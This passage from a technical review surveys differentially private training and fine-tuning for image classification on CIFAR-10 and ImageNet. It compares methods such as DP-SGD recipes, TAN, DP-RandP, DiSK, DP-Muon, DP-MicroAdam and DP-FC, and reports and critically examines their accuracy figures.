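The method averages the gradients of a photograph's 16 copies before clipping, so one photograph still moves the sum by at most the clipping length, and the same noise gives the same privacy. If DP-SGD clipped the 16 gradients separately and added them up, one photograph could move the sum by 16 times that length, and the noise would have to grow to match. On the 16-layer network, accuracy rose steadily as the number of copies, K, went from 2 to 32, and computation rose in proportion.

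Sander and colleagues give another reason why the copies help. Without augmentation, the network soon learns the easy images, and their gradients shrink towards zero. DP-SGD adds the same noise at every step however small the gradients are, so training on these images wastes part of the privacy budget. When they plotted gradient lengths during training, a growing number fell to zero without augmentation, while the lengths stayed closer together with strong augmentation.

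The last change, parameter averaging, keeps a running average of the weights over many steps and uses it as the final model. The noise from different steps partly cancels. Averaging does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD's guarantee already covers every intermediate model. It added 1.3 points and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 to 0.2.

The final network scored 81.5% on its training images and 79.7% on test images, while the same architecture trained without privacy exceeds 95% on test images. The private network's main problem is therefore fitting the training images, and it overfits very little. De and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout, two standard guards against overfitting, both reduced accuracy, so they dropped them.

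Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, so the experiment measures the effect of the changes together and in this order. It does not test what 16 copies would add to a network trained in small batches, or whether weight standardization still matters once averaging is in place.

### The same recipe on ImageNet

On ImageNet, De and colleagues trained NF-ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet that already includes weight standardization and is designed to train without normalization layers. They used batches of 16,384 and four copies of each image. At ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the network reached 32.4% top-1 and 55.8% top-5 accuracy.

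That is more than four times the 6.9% of Kurakin and colleagues, with a larger network and a tighter privacy budget. The earlier preference for small networks evidently depended on short runs with small batches. But the two experiments differ in architecture, batch size, augmentation and number of passes through the data. De and colleagues did not repeat their step-by-step comparison on ImageNet, so these runs don't show how many of the 25 points came from each change.

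The 32.4% also comes from a single run after very little tuning. De and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images for choosing the learning rate and the noise multiplier, but the computation each run required limited them to a handful of settings and one random seed. The result shows that DP-SGD can do at least this well on ImageNet, but not how much better it could do.

### Searching at constant total noise

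Sander and colleagues report that reproducing the ImageNet run takes four days on 32 A100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. That is too much computing to repeat for dozens of settings. Their method, TAN (short for "total amount of noise"), tries settings in runs that need less computing but have the same noise as the full run.

Dividing both the batch size B and the noise multiplier σ by 128 leaves the noise on each coordinate, σC/B, unchanged. A full run with B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5 adds noise of about 0.00015 per coordinate, as does a small run with B = 128 and σ ≈ 0.02. Over the same 72,000 steps, the small run needs 1/128 of the computation and takes less than a day on one A100. Its ε is so large that it provides no meaningful privacy, so it serves only to find settings for a single large run that does satisfy the privacy guarantee.

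The method works if the accuracy of large runs can be predicted from small ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed almost constant as batch size and σ grew together. On ImageNet it fell linearly with the logarithm of the batch size, so a few small runs are enough to estimate the accuracy of a large one. Sander and colleagues suspect that the randomness of small batches helps training, as it does without privacy. If so, large batches hurt learning, and private training uses them only because the accounting then gives a lower privacy loss.

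Their search started from their own rerun of the recipe by De and colleagues, which reached 30.2% instead of the original 32.4%. In simulations with batches of 128, three changes helped:

- A learning rate of 8 instead of 4, without momentum, added 1.0 point. Momentum mixes earlier gradients into each update.
- A decay of 0.999 instead of 0.99999 in the parameter averaging added 1.2 points. The larger value averages over roughly 100,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run.
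- Eight mildly altered copies of each image instead of four added 3.0 points. The alterations were a slightly shifted crop, a possible mirror flip and small colour changes.

A full-size run with these settings reached 36.1%. Further small runs used different numbers of steps with the total noise held constant. Compared with 72,000 steps, accuracy rose by 1.3 points with 18,000 steps, but fell by 6.2 points with 9,000 and by 1.9 points with 288,000. Another full-size run, with 18,000 steps and batches of 32,768, reached 39.2% at ε = 8. This gain of 3.1 points was more than twice what the small runs had suggested.

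In the same search, NF-ResNet-50 did best, classical ResNets came next, and vision transformers did worst. Vision transformers, or ViTs, cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Sander and colleagues reason that a transformer has to use its limited number of noisy training steps to learn regularities of images that are built into a convolutional network. Plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum beat private versions of Adam, a popular optimizer, on every architecture, including the transformers.

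Training on all of ImageNet instead of half of it, with the same batch size, noise and steps, raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut the approximate ε from 18 to 8. On CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images raised accuracy from 59.9% to 74.0% and cut ε from 150 to 7.

The reported ε does not include the privacy loss from the low-compute search for settings. Each small run trains on the protected images with almost no protection, and its result influences the final settings. Sander and colleagues follow the usual practice of leaving this loss out, on the assumption that a handful of settings can reveal very little about any one image. They also accept that an organization forbidden to train without privacy on its data cannot search this way, and suggest tuning on a similar public dataset. The 39.2% accuracy therefore assumes that good settings for ImageNet are already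 known. On a new sensitive dataset, the settings would have to come from other data.

### Pretraining on synthetic images

Pretraining helps private training so much that researchers have looked for ways to do it without photographs. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) pretrain on pictures generated from random processes. Some come from an untrained image generator, and others from short graphics programs that draw coloured textures. The pictures show no person or object, so learning from them reveals nothing about anyone.

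Their method, DP-RandP, has three phases:

1. Train a network on the synthetic pictures, without noise, to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same picture.
2. Freeze the network and spend a small part of the privacy budget training a final classifier on the private images.
3. Spend the rest of the budget training all the weights.

On CIFAR-10, DP-RandP reached 72.3% at ε = 1 and 85.3% at ε = 8, compared with 56.8% and 79.5% for De and colleagues with the same 16-layer network. Pretraining on synthetic images added only 2.7 points in ordinary training, but 12.5 points with σ = 9.3, the noise level for ε = 1. This agrees with the argument by Ganesh and colleagues that noise does the most harm before the weights reach a good region. It also shows that public data need not resemble the private data to be useful.

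Skipping the second phase lowered accuracy by 3.3 points at ε = 1 but by only 0.8 points at ε = 8. Stopping after the second phase works well only for very small budgets. A classifier on frozen synthetic features reached 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, about the accuracy De and colleagues reached at ε = 1, but it did not exceed 74% even without noise.

On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues privately trained only a classifier on top of a frozen ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer pretrained on the texture programs. Their full method privately trains all the network's weights, which takes too much computation there. Training only the classifier gave about 33% accuracy at ε = 8, the same as the four-day run on 32 chips. They then built the classifier's input from several of the network's blocks instead of only the last. They also scaled every input to the same length and subtracted an average,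 estimated with a small part of the privacy budget. Together these changes raised accuracy to 39.39% at ε = 8, and the same method reached 26.54% at ε = 1. Training the classifier takes a little over five hours on one A100.

A classifier that takes input from all twelve blocks of ViT-Base has about 37 million weights, more than an entire ResNet-50, yet it still trains well under noise. This is further evidence that the number of privately trained weights does not alone determine how well a model trains under noise.

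The 39.39% is the highest ImageNet accuracy that any of these projects has reached without photographs from outside the protected set. It beats the 39.2% of Sander and colleagues by less than 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful when the older figure comes from one run. The methods also differ, since 39.2% is the record for training a network privately from random weights, while the 39.39% comes from a network that was pretrained on synthetic textures and then frozen.

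### Optimizers that clean up the noisy gradient

Because post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, several groups have tried to separate the gradient from the noise after DP-SGD has added it.

*DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the true gradient from its noisy version with a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from unreliable measurements. The filter predicts the current gradient by adding the change expected from the last movement of the weights to its previous estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new noisy gradient. DiSK works out the expected change by comparing the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

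A full Kalman filter would need a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Zhang and colleagues replace it with two fixed numbers, κ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 on ImageNet. Each step then goes as follows:

1. For each image, compute the gradient at the current weights and at a point half of the previous step further on.
2. Combine the two with weights of about 0.14 and 0.86.
3. Clip the combination, add up the results over the batch, and add noise as usual.
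4. Set the new estimate to 0.7 times this noisy gradient plus 0.3 times the previous estimate.

Clipping comes after the combination, so the limit on each image's influence is unchanged. The blending in step 4 reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each update by about a quarter, but some of each step's noise carries over into later steps. The second gradient can as much as double the computation.

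Zhang and colleagues reran the code that De's group had released and improved, with its newer privacy accountant, and got 33.56% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. Adding the filter raised accuracy to 36.89%. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the filter helps this recipe. However, the baseline used less computation. With twice the work per step, it could use twice as many copies of each image, which helped in every test by De and colleagues.

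It is unclear which network produced the 36.89%. The main text of *DISK* attributes the ImageNet curves to a ViT-small, but a summary table lists a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 is more likely, because the appendix describes the rerun of De's recipe as using weight standardization, a technique for convolutions.

Zhang and colleagues call 36.89% a new record, and Shanmugam and colleagues repeat the description, but it is 2.3 points below the 39.2% that Sander and colleagues had published two years earlier. *DiSK* compares its ImageNet result only with De's recipe and does not cite the TAN paper. Its δ of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ is stricter than Sander and colleagues' 8 × 10⁻⁷, but by the approximation above this requires only about 4% more noise. On CIFAR-100, too, DiSK's claimed record of 42.0% at ε = 8 is lower than the 44.2% that Tang and colleagues had already measured for their plain DP-SGD baseline.

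DP-Muon, the optimizer by Shanmugam and colleagues, applies the spectral orthogonalization described in the previous section, which uses patterns within one gradient instead of across steps. They trained NF-ResNet-50 on ImageNet three times with each optimizer, using batches of 32,768 images, 120 passes through the data and four copies of each image.

| Optimizer | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 18.47% | 24.60% |
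| DP-AdamW, a private form of Adam | 10.37% | 18.64% |
| DP-Muon | 20.97% | 27.32% |

These are the only from-scratch ImageNet runs described here that repeat each setting with several seeds. At ε = 8, the standard deviation was 1.18 points for DP-SGD and 0.16 for DP-Muon, so DP-Muon's 2.72-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still depend on tuning. In the same paper's CIFAR-100 experiments with batches of 2,048, raising DP-SGD's learning rate from 0.3 to 1.0 increased its accuracy from 25.2% to 29.3%, more than the ImageNet gain. With tuned learning rates, DP-SGD beat DP-Muon at that batch size.

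Their CIFAR-10 tests also cast some doubt on how far DiSK's gains carry over to large batches. At ε = 4, the filter raised DP-SGD's accuracy from 39.4% to 49.0% with batches of 256, but only from 39.3% to 39.9% with batches of 4,096. When the number of passes over the data is fixed, larger batches leave fewer steps for the filter to average over. However, the test used κ = 1.5, while Zhang and colleagues had tried only values between 0.5 and 0.99, so it may not show the filter's best performance.

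*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) adapts Adam to private training. Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Privacy noise inflates all the estimates of gradient size by the same amount, which makes the step sizes nearly uniform. DP-MicroAdam updates only the roughly 1% of weights with the largest noisy gradients at each step. It stores the remaining gradients in a buffer and adds them back at the next step. Noise in the buffer tends to cancel over time, while a weak but consistent signal builds up until it is large enough for the weight to be updated.

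DP-MicroAdam reached 38.1% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 with the 16-layer Wide-ResNet. This network has about three million weights, roughly an eighth as many as a ResNet-50, yet its accuracy is only about a point below the 39.2% that Hudişteanu and colleagues name as the state of the art. They used Adam's default settings and did not tune the clipping length, which makes the method attractive when every extra run uses up some of the privacy budget.

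It is unclear how much of the 38.1% comes from the optimizer. Hudişteanu and colleagues compare it with the 32.4% that De and colleagues got with a different network, and report no DP-SGD run on ImageNet with their own. On CIFAR-10, where they ran both optimizers on the same network, DP-MicroAdam beat DP-SGD by only 0.4 points at ε = 8 (71.4% against 71.0%) and trailed it by 1.9 points at ε = 2. The optimizer therefore probably doesn't account for the whole 5.7-point gain on ImageNet. Their DP-SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 was also weak, since De and colleagues got 79.5% from the same architecture.

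### Why one network scores anywhere from 24.6% to 39.2%

The improvements from new optimizers are small compared with the differences between reported baseline results. All the results below are for NF-ResNet-50 trained with plain DP-SGD at ε = 8.

| Run | Batch size | Steps | Copies per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanmugam and colleagues, mean of three | 32,768 | about 4,700 | 4 | 24.6% |
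| Sander and colleagues, rerun of De's recipe | 16,384 | 72,000 | 4 | 30.2% |
| De and colleagues, original | 16,384 | | 4 | 32.4% |
| Sander and colleagues, new settings | 16,384 | 72,000 | 8 | 36.1% |
| Sander and colleagues, new settings and fewer steps | 32,768 | 18,000 | 8 | 39.2% |

Short training probably explains much of the lowest figure, 24.6%. That run made 120 passes through the data, or about 4,700 steps, while the best run made about 460 passes. In simulations by Sander and colleagues, accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between 18,000 and 9,000 steps. A short run also needs more total noise for the same privacy. With about a quarter of the steps, matching the best run's total noise would mean lowering σ from 2.5 to about 1.3, below the threshold of 2, and the run had to add more noise than that to stay at ε = 8.

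Shanmugam and colleagues lower the learning rate gradually during training and use momentum in their standard DP-SGD, whereas a constant rate without momentum worked best in the TAN search. Using half as many copies of each image would lower accuracy by a few more points.

None of this explains the 2.2-point gap between the original recipe and its rerun, which were meant to be the same. The cause may be different software or chance. Shanmugam and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.18 points for DP-SGD. If other recipes vary as much, a 2.2-point difference between two single runs is not unusual, and the 1.1-point difference between DP-MicroAdam and the record does not show which is more accurate.

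Comparisons within a paper are more informative than rankings across papers. Zhang and colleagues, in their reruns, and Shanmugam and colleagues, in a three-seed comparison, changed only the optimizer and gained about three percentage points. But their baselines, 33.56% and 24.60%, are below what good settings alone achieve. Nobody has yet added a filter or an orthogonalization step to the 39.2% recipe of Sander and colleagues, which already solves some of the noise problem, so the gain there could be smaller. On the existing evidence, someone with a fixed amount of computation would do better to copy that recipe's settings than to switch optimizers.

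### Private pretraining on web images

Researchers have also used ImageNet to test models trained privately on other data. They train a general vision model, which turns any picture into a useful description, on a large collection of web images that the privacy guarantee protects. To measure the model's quality, they freeze it and train a linear classifier on ImageNet's labelled photographs with ordinary training, without added noise.

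Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained *ViP* with DP-SGD at ε = 8 on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of each image. Many other label-free methods compare each image with the rest of the batch, which ties the gradients together much as batch normalization does. Filling in hidden parts uses one image at a time, so it suits per-example clipping. A linear classifier on ViP's features reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The frozen transformer that Tang and colleagues used came from the same project, which also begins with synthetic textures.

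In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model, DP-Cap, to write an image's caption instead of reconstructing its hidden parts. They used 233 million captioned images, again at ε = 8, and the linear classifier reached 65.8% accuracy. A caption summarizes the important content of a picture in a few words, so the model may learn more from each noisy training step than it would by reconstructing pixels.

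Neither figure is comparable with 39.2%, because the guarantee for ViP and DP-Cap covers the web images but not the ImageNet photographs, on which the final classifier trains without noise. The two models do show how much a larger dataset helps private training. DP-Cap's training collection is about 180 times as large as ImageNet, and for the same ε, number of steps and number of weights, the noise in each update shrinks by the same factor.

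## Experiments in private fine-tuning of large pretrained models

The accuracy of private fine-tuning on ImageNet rose from 47.9% in February 2022 to 88.5% in 2023, while that of private training without outside photographs stayed below 40%. Most of the gain came from better pretrained networks. Better optimizers added about one percentage point at ε = 8 and almost nine at ε = 0.1.

### Pretraining on Places365

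Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without privacy on Places365, a public set of 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They then replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fine-tuned the model with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Places365 shows landscapes and buildings, while ImageNet has many animals, so they considered the pair a reasonable imitation of real cases where the public and private images differ.

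ResNet-18 has four groups of blocks and a final classifier. The experiments varied the number of frozen groups from none to all four. With batches of 4,096 and 70 epochs, training everything from random weights gave 20.6% accuracy. Starting from weights pretrained on Places365 raised this to 37.7%. Freezing three groups gave 40.7%, and freezing all four, which leaves little more than the classifier to train, gave 36.9%.

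Raising the batch size to 65,536 widened the difference. Training only the last group and the classifier, with the first three groups frozen, gave 47.9%, the best result of the project, against 38.0% with all four groups frozen. The features learned from scenes were evidently not good enough for ImageNet, and improving them with private training added about ten points. This gain required many steps, though. With batches of about a million images, 70 passes are only about 85 steps, and accuracy fell to 18.4% with three groups frozen but only to 34.7% with four, because a classifier on fixed features can learn in far fewer steps than the layers beneath it.

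The abstract compares 47.9% accuracy with privacy to 75% for "the same network" without it. But the paper reports non-private accuracies of 70.8% for ResNet-18 after 90 passes over the data and 75.3% for the larger ResNet-50, so the fair gap for ResNet-18 is about 23 points.

### Pretraining on JFT

Two months later, De and colleagues pretrained on Google's JFT collections. JFT-300M has about 170 times as many images as Places365, and its 18,000 labels cover far more than scenes. Before pretraining, they removed JFT images that matched ImageNet photographs, because the privacy guarantee fails if the network has already seen the protected images without noise. (An early version of the paper contained an error in this step, which they later corrected.)

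At ε = 8, an NF-ResNet-50 pretrained on JFT-300M reached 75.4% when they trained only its last layer. Four further changes raised the accuracy:

- A deeper network, NF-ResNet-200, reached 79.9%.
- Batches of 262,144 instead of 1,024, with about six times as many passes through the data, raised it to 81.3%.
- Pretraining on JFT-4B instead of JFT-300M raised it to 82.2%.
- NFNet-F3, a stronger network that had made two passes over JFT-4B instead of one, reached 86.7%.

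Three of the four changes concern only the pretrained network, and together they account for almost ten of the eleven points. In all the fine-tuning experiments, a network that was better before private training was also better after it.

NFNet-F3 also stayed accurate under smaller privacy budgets, reaching 77.6% at ε = 0.1, 83.8% at 0.5, 84.4% at 1, 85.6% at 2 and 86.0% at 4, compared with 88.5% without privacy. Each figure comes from a limited search with a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring budgets mean little.

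The 1.8-point gap at ε = 8 may overstate how much accuracy is lost to noise. The non-private run used stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training and only makes sense if those blocks are being trained. That run therefore probably trained the whole network, while the private run trained only the last layer.

### Why the last layer was enough

De and colleagues found that, with batches of 1,024, training only the last layer worked slightly better than training the whole network for NF-ResNets of every depth they tried. This is surprising because training all layers can in principle do everything last-layer training can.

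Berrada and colleagues suspect that the reason is the similarity between JFT and ImageNet, which both consist of ordinary web photographs. With the same family of networks, they found that training all the layers was clearly better on a scene dataset and two chest X-ray datasets. Kurakin and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, since their pretraining images were less like ImageNet and training one more group of blocks helped a great deal.

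Similarity explains why the last layer does well, but not why training the other layers privately lowers accuracy. Without privacy, training them helps. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches without privacy for six networks pretrained on JFT, with an ordinary batch size of 512. Training all layers gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.6 points higher than training only the last. Among the vision transformers, the advantage shrank as the pretrained network got stronger, from 3.6 points for ViT-B/16 to 1.8 for ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-4B. So with strong features, noise and clipping need to reduce the accuracy of all-layer training by only about two points for last-layer training to do better.

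Clipping accounts for some of that loss. Suppose one image's gradient has length 3 in the last layer and length 4 in all the others combined. The whole gradient has length 5, and clipping it to length 1 leaves a last-layer part of length 0.6. If only the last layer is trained, the same image's last-layer gradient has length 1 after clipping. The noise on each weight is the same in both cases, so in this example training all the layers weakens the classifier's signal by 40%. It also adds noise to the lower layers.

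With very large batches, training all layers loses its advantage over training only the classifier, even without noise. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 with batches of about a million images, and both approaches reached 82.5% accuracy without privacy and 81.0% with it. But these ties are weak evidence about the lower layers, because when training all layers, the search could choose a separate learning rate for the pretrained ones, as low as a hundred-thousandth of the classifier's. At that rate, the pretrained layers barely move and the two approaches are nearly the same.

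### Large batches and the LAMB optimizer

Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues limited themselves to ten passes through ImageNet. They wanted large batches for privacy, but with a batch of a million images, ten passes are only about 12 steps, too few for plain SGD with momentum to learn a good classifier. When they trained only the last layer of ResNet50x4, a ResNet-50 with four times as many channels, accuracy without privacy fell from 74.1% at a batch size of 131,072 to 46.1% at a million.

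They replaced momentum with LAMB, an optimizer that other researchers had designed for large-batch training. LAMB computes the Adam update, which moves weights with small gradients about as far as weights with large ones. It then rescales each layer's update so that its norm is proportional to the norm of that layer's weights.

The private version applies LAMB to the gradient after clipping and adding noise, so LAMB does not weaken the privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 and a batch size of a million, LAMB raised private last-layer accuracy from 49.2% to 68.8% on ResNet50x4 and from 65.3% to 70.6% on ViT-B/16. The paper's introduction gives the ResNet gain as 47.1% to 68.8%, but the 47.1% comes from a batch half that size.

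LAMB's layer-by-layer rescaling mattered little when only one layer was trained. On ViT-H/14, LAMB and Adam both reached 81.0% accuracy, while momentum reached 77.2%, so LAMB's advantage over momentum came from its Adam update.

Even with LAMB, taking so few steps lowered accuracy. Without privacy, fine-tuning the last layer of ViT-H/14 reached 86.9% with small batches and 82.5% with batches of a million. Adding privacy lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points, to 81.0%. About three-quarters of the loss that seemed to come from privacy was therefore due to optimization.

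### Zero initialization and a single step

The choice of starting weights mattered more than the choice of optimizer. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues started the last layer's weights at zero. When they used the standard small random values instead, ViT-H/14's accuracy under private training stayed at the level of random guessing.

The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If the weights start at zero, the scores after one step depend only on that step, so halving the learning rate halves every score and leaves the predictions unchanged. The learning rate can therefore be tiny without any loss of accuracy. Random starting weights add random scores, which outweigh the effect of a small step. A larger learning rate could overcome them, but it would also increase the noise in every step.

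One pass through the data gave slightly better results than ten, so the researchers tried a single training step on all 1.28 million images. They also lowered the image resolution from 384 to 256 pixels and cropped every image at its centre. With these changes, fine-tuning the last layer of a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-4B gave 81.7% accuracy at every ε from 4 to 10, averaged over five runs. At ε = 1, accuracy was 81.1%.

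Before the single training step, the layer's biases are −10, so the network gives every class a probability near zero. The gradient for a class is then almost exactly the negative sum of the feature vectors of that class's images. A plain gradient step would turn each class's weights into a noisy average of the features of its roughly 1,280 images, and the classifier would assign a new image to the class whose average it matches best. Adam's first update instead changes almost every weight by the same size, up or down, so the step mainly records whether each feature tends to be positive or negative in that class.

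A single step on the full dataset also needs little noise, because privacy loss does not accumulate over steps. At ε = 8, the noise multiplier is only about 0.7, and the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is about 60 times smaller than in the 4,000-step run by De and colleagues with NF-ResNet-200. But accuracy did not improve between ε = 4 and ε = 10, so noise was no longer the limit. With only one step, the classifier could reach only 81.7%, five points below the 86.9% that ordinary training reached with the same features.

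### Using the covariance of the features

An optimizer that makes more progress per step would help close this gap. Last-layer training makes such optimizers computationally practical, because the features are fixed and researchers can compute them once and store them. Mehta, Krichene and colleagues tested several in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (November 2022).

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate of 0.01 removes the error in the steep direction in one step. In the gentle direction it removes only 1% of the remaining error per step, so reducing that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 460 steps. A much larger learning rate would make the steep direction diverge. Newton's method divides the gradient by the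 curvature in each direction, so it removes both errors in one step on a quadratic loss like this one. For a fixed privacy budget, taking fewer steps also means adding less noise at each step.

The curvature depends on the private images, however, so it needs noise too. The researchers compared three ways of obtaining it.

**DP-Newton** computes the exact curvature of the logistic loss, the usual loss for classification. It needs a separate matrix for each of the 1,000 classes, with 2.8 billion entries in all, and must recompute and protect these matrices at every step because they change with the weights. Every image contributes to every class's matrix, which makes the required noise about √1,000 ≈ 32 times larger.

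**DP-LS** replaces the logistic loss with least squares, whose curvature does not depend on the weights. For a feature vector x, let G be the sum of xxᵀ over all images, A_j the same sum over the images of class j, and b_j the sum of the feature vectors of class j. The best weights for class j are then

θ_j = (A_j + αG + λI)⁻¹ b_j,

where α sets how much errors on the wrong classes count and λ keeps the weights small. The algorithm adds noise to G, A_j and b_j once and solves the equation. Each image affects G and the sums for its own class only, so the noise does not grow with the number of classes.

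**DP-FC** keeps the logistic loss but uses the noisy G in place of its true curvature:

1. Clip every feature vector, average xxᵀ over the n training images, and add noise and a small multiple of the identity matrix. Call the result G̃.
2. At each step, compute the noisy average gradient as in DP-SGD, with the whole training set as the batch. Call the result g̃.
3. Update the weights by θ ← θ − η g̃ G̃⁻¹, and repeat from step 2.

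Releasing G̃ uses as much of the privacy budget as one gradient step, and the algorithm reuses G̃ throughout. A run of ten steps therefore releases eleven noisy quantities. By the square-root rule for composition, each needs about a tenth of the noise that De and colleagues had to add at each of the 1,000 steps for NFNet-F3.

The table gives top-1 accuracy for classifiers trained on features from ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on about three billion JFT images. Adam with private gradients is the baseline.

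| Method | Steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Adam | 10 | 75.6% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| DP-Newton | 10 | 80.1% | 82.9% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| DP-LS | 1 | 84.1% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| DP-FC | 1 | 84.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| DP-FC | 10 | 83.7% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% |

Newton's method performs best without privacy but worst at ε = 8, where the noise needed to privatize its exact curvature outweighs the benefit. DP-LS works better at small privacy budgets and DP-FC at larger ones. Running Adam for 100 steps instead of ten raised its accuracy without privacy to 88.6%, but lowered it to 86.3% at ε = 8 because each step needed more noise.

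The choice of method mattered more when the features were weaker. The researchers also used ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a public set of about 14 million images. ImageNet is a subset of it, so they first removed the overlapping images. At ε = 8, DP-FC reached 77.1% and Adam 71.0%, a gap of about six points, compared with 1.3 with JFT features. The best non-private result was 78.3%.

Some of the paper's figures for very small ε are hard to reconcile with its algorithms. It reports 82.4% for DP-LS at ε = 0.01, where releasing three noisy quantities at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ requires a noise multiplier of at least about 540. In the most favourable case, all 1,280 images of a class have the same feature vector, clipped to length 1, and the vectors of different classes are orthogonal. The right class then scores 1,280 before noise, and every class's score carries noise with a standard deviation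 of 540. The largest noise among the 999 wrong classes is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, or 1,750, so the right class would score highest only about one time in five. For Newton's method, the same rough check fails even at ε = 0.1, where the table shows 80.1%. The error could be in the experiments, the printed algorithms or the noise calculation. The DP-FC results from ε = 0.1 upwards pass the check, so it does not cast doubt on the headline figures of 84.3% and 88.0%.

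### The 88.5% result

In 2023, Berrada and colleagues went back to ordinary DP-SGD and used a better network. They pretrained NFNet-F7+ on JFT-4B for four epochs, then trained its last layer privately for 1,000 steps with batches of 262,144. It reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, 1.4 points below the same network fine-tuned without privacy. At ε = 1, it reached 86.8% after 750 steps.

The same paper reports 87% for NFNet-F3 at ε = 8. The larger network leads by about 1.5 points with privacy and by nearly the same margin without it, so the new record came almost entirely from the stronger pretrained network.

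DP-FC on ViT-G/14 features also reached 86.8% at ε = 1, although its best non-private accuracy is lower, at 88.9%. This suggests that a better optimizer would still help NFNet-F7+, at least at small ε, but neither group tried the combination.

| Year | Network | Pretraining images | Trained privately | ε | Private accuracy | Non-private accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ResNet-18 | Places365 | last block group and classifier | 10 | 47.9% | 70.8% | Kurakin and colleagues |
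| 2022 | NF-ResNet-50 | JFT-300M | last layer | 8 | 75.4% | – | De and colleagues |
| 2022 | ViT-H/14 | JFT-4B | last layer, one step | 4 to 10 | 81.7% | 86.9% | Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues |
| 2022 | NF-ResNet-200 | JFT-4B | last layer | 8 | 82.2% | – | De and colleagues |
| 2022 | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | last layer | 0.5 | 83.8% | 88.5% | De and colleagues |
| 2022 | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | last layer | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% | De and colleagues |
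| 2022 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K without overlaps | last layer | 8 | 77.1% | 78.3% | Mehta, Krichene and colleagues |
| 2022 | ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | last layer | 0.1 | 84.3% | 88.9% | Mehta, Krichene and colleagues |
| 2022 | ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | last layer | 8 | 88.0% | 88.9% | Mehta, Krichene and colleagues |
| 2023 | NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | last layer | 1 | 86.8% | 89.9% | Berrada and colleagues |
| 2023 | NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | last layer | 8 | 88.5% | 89.9% | Berrada and colleagues |

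The non-private figures come from different training procedures. The 70.8% for ResNet-18 comes from ordinary training without Places365, and the figures for the three vision transformers come from training only the last layer. Fine-tuning all of ViT-G/14 without privacy gives 90.45%, so the gap for that network at ε = 8 is 0.9 points against last-layer training and about 2.5 points against full fine-tuning.

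### Results since 2023 and openly available models

The 88.5% figure is three years old, and it is unclear whether anyone has passed it. Several recent papers test private fine-tuning, but on other datasets, so they cannot settle this. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100. At ε = 8, their DP-MicroAdam reached 83.6%, against 80.4% and 78.5% for two other methods that update only some of the weights. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) examines the choice of clipping length on CIFAR-100, SUN397 (scenes) and Cassava (plant photographs).

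The networks behind the best ImageNet results are also hard for outsiders to use, since Google has not released JFT. Natural substitutes are strong public models such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, and variants of CLIP, which learn by matching images to captions. None of the ImageNet results above uses one of them. Testing them would take little compute, because it needs only their stored features and a method such as DP-FC.

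Interpreting the result would be harder because someone who downloads a pretrained model cannot remove ImageNet photographs from its training set, whereas De and colleagues could remove them from JFT before pretraining. If the set contained those photographs, the network would already have learned from them without noise, and the stated ε would not describe what the final model reveals about them. For this reason, Berrada and colleagues declined to report ImageNet results for their networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. An openly available model would be a sound basis for this test only if its developers had documented that they excluded ImageNet.

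### Training the features under privacy

The small losses in the table are for networks whose features already separate ImageNet's classes well. The private images are then needed only to train a linear classifier on those features. This takes few steps, and noise has little effect on averages over about 1,280 images per class. Whether a real task is like this depends on finding public images similar enough to the private ones, which critics of these experiments doubt is possible.

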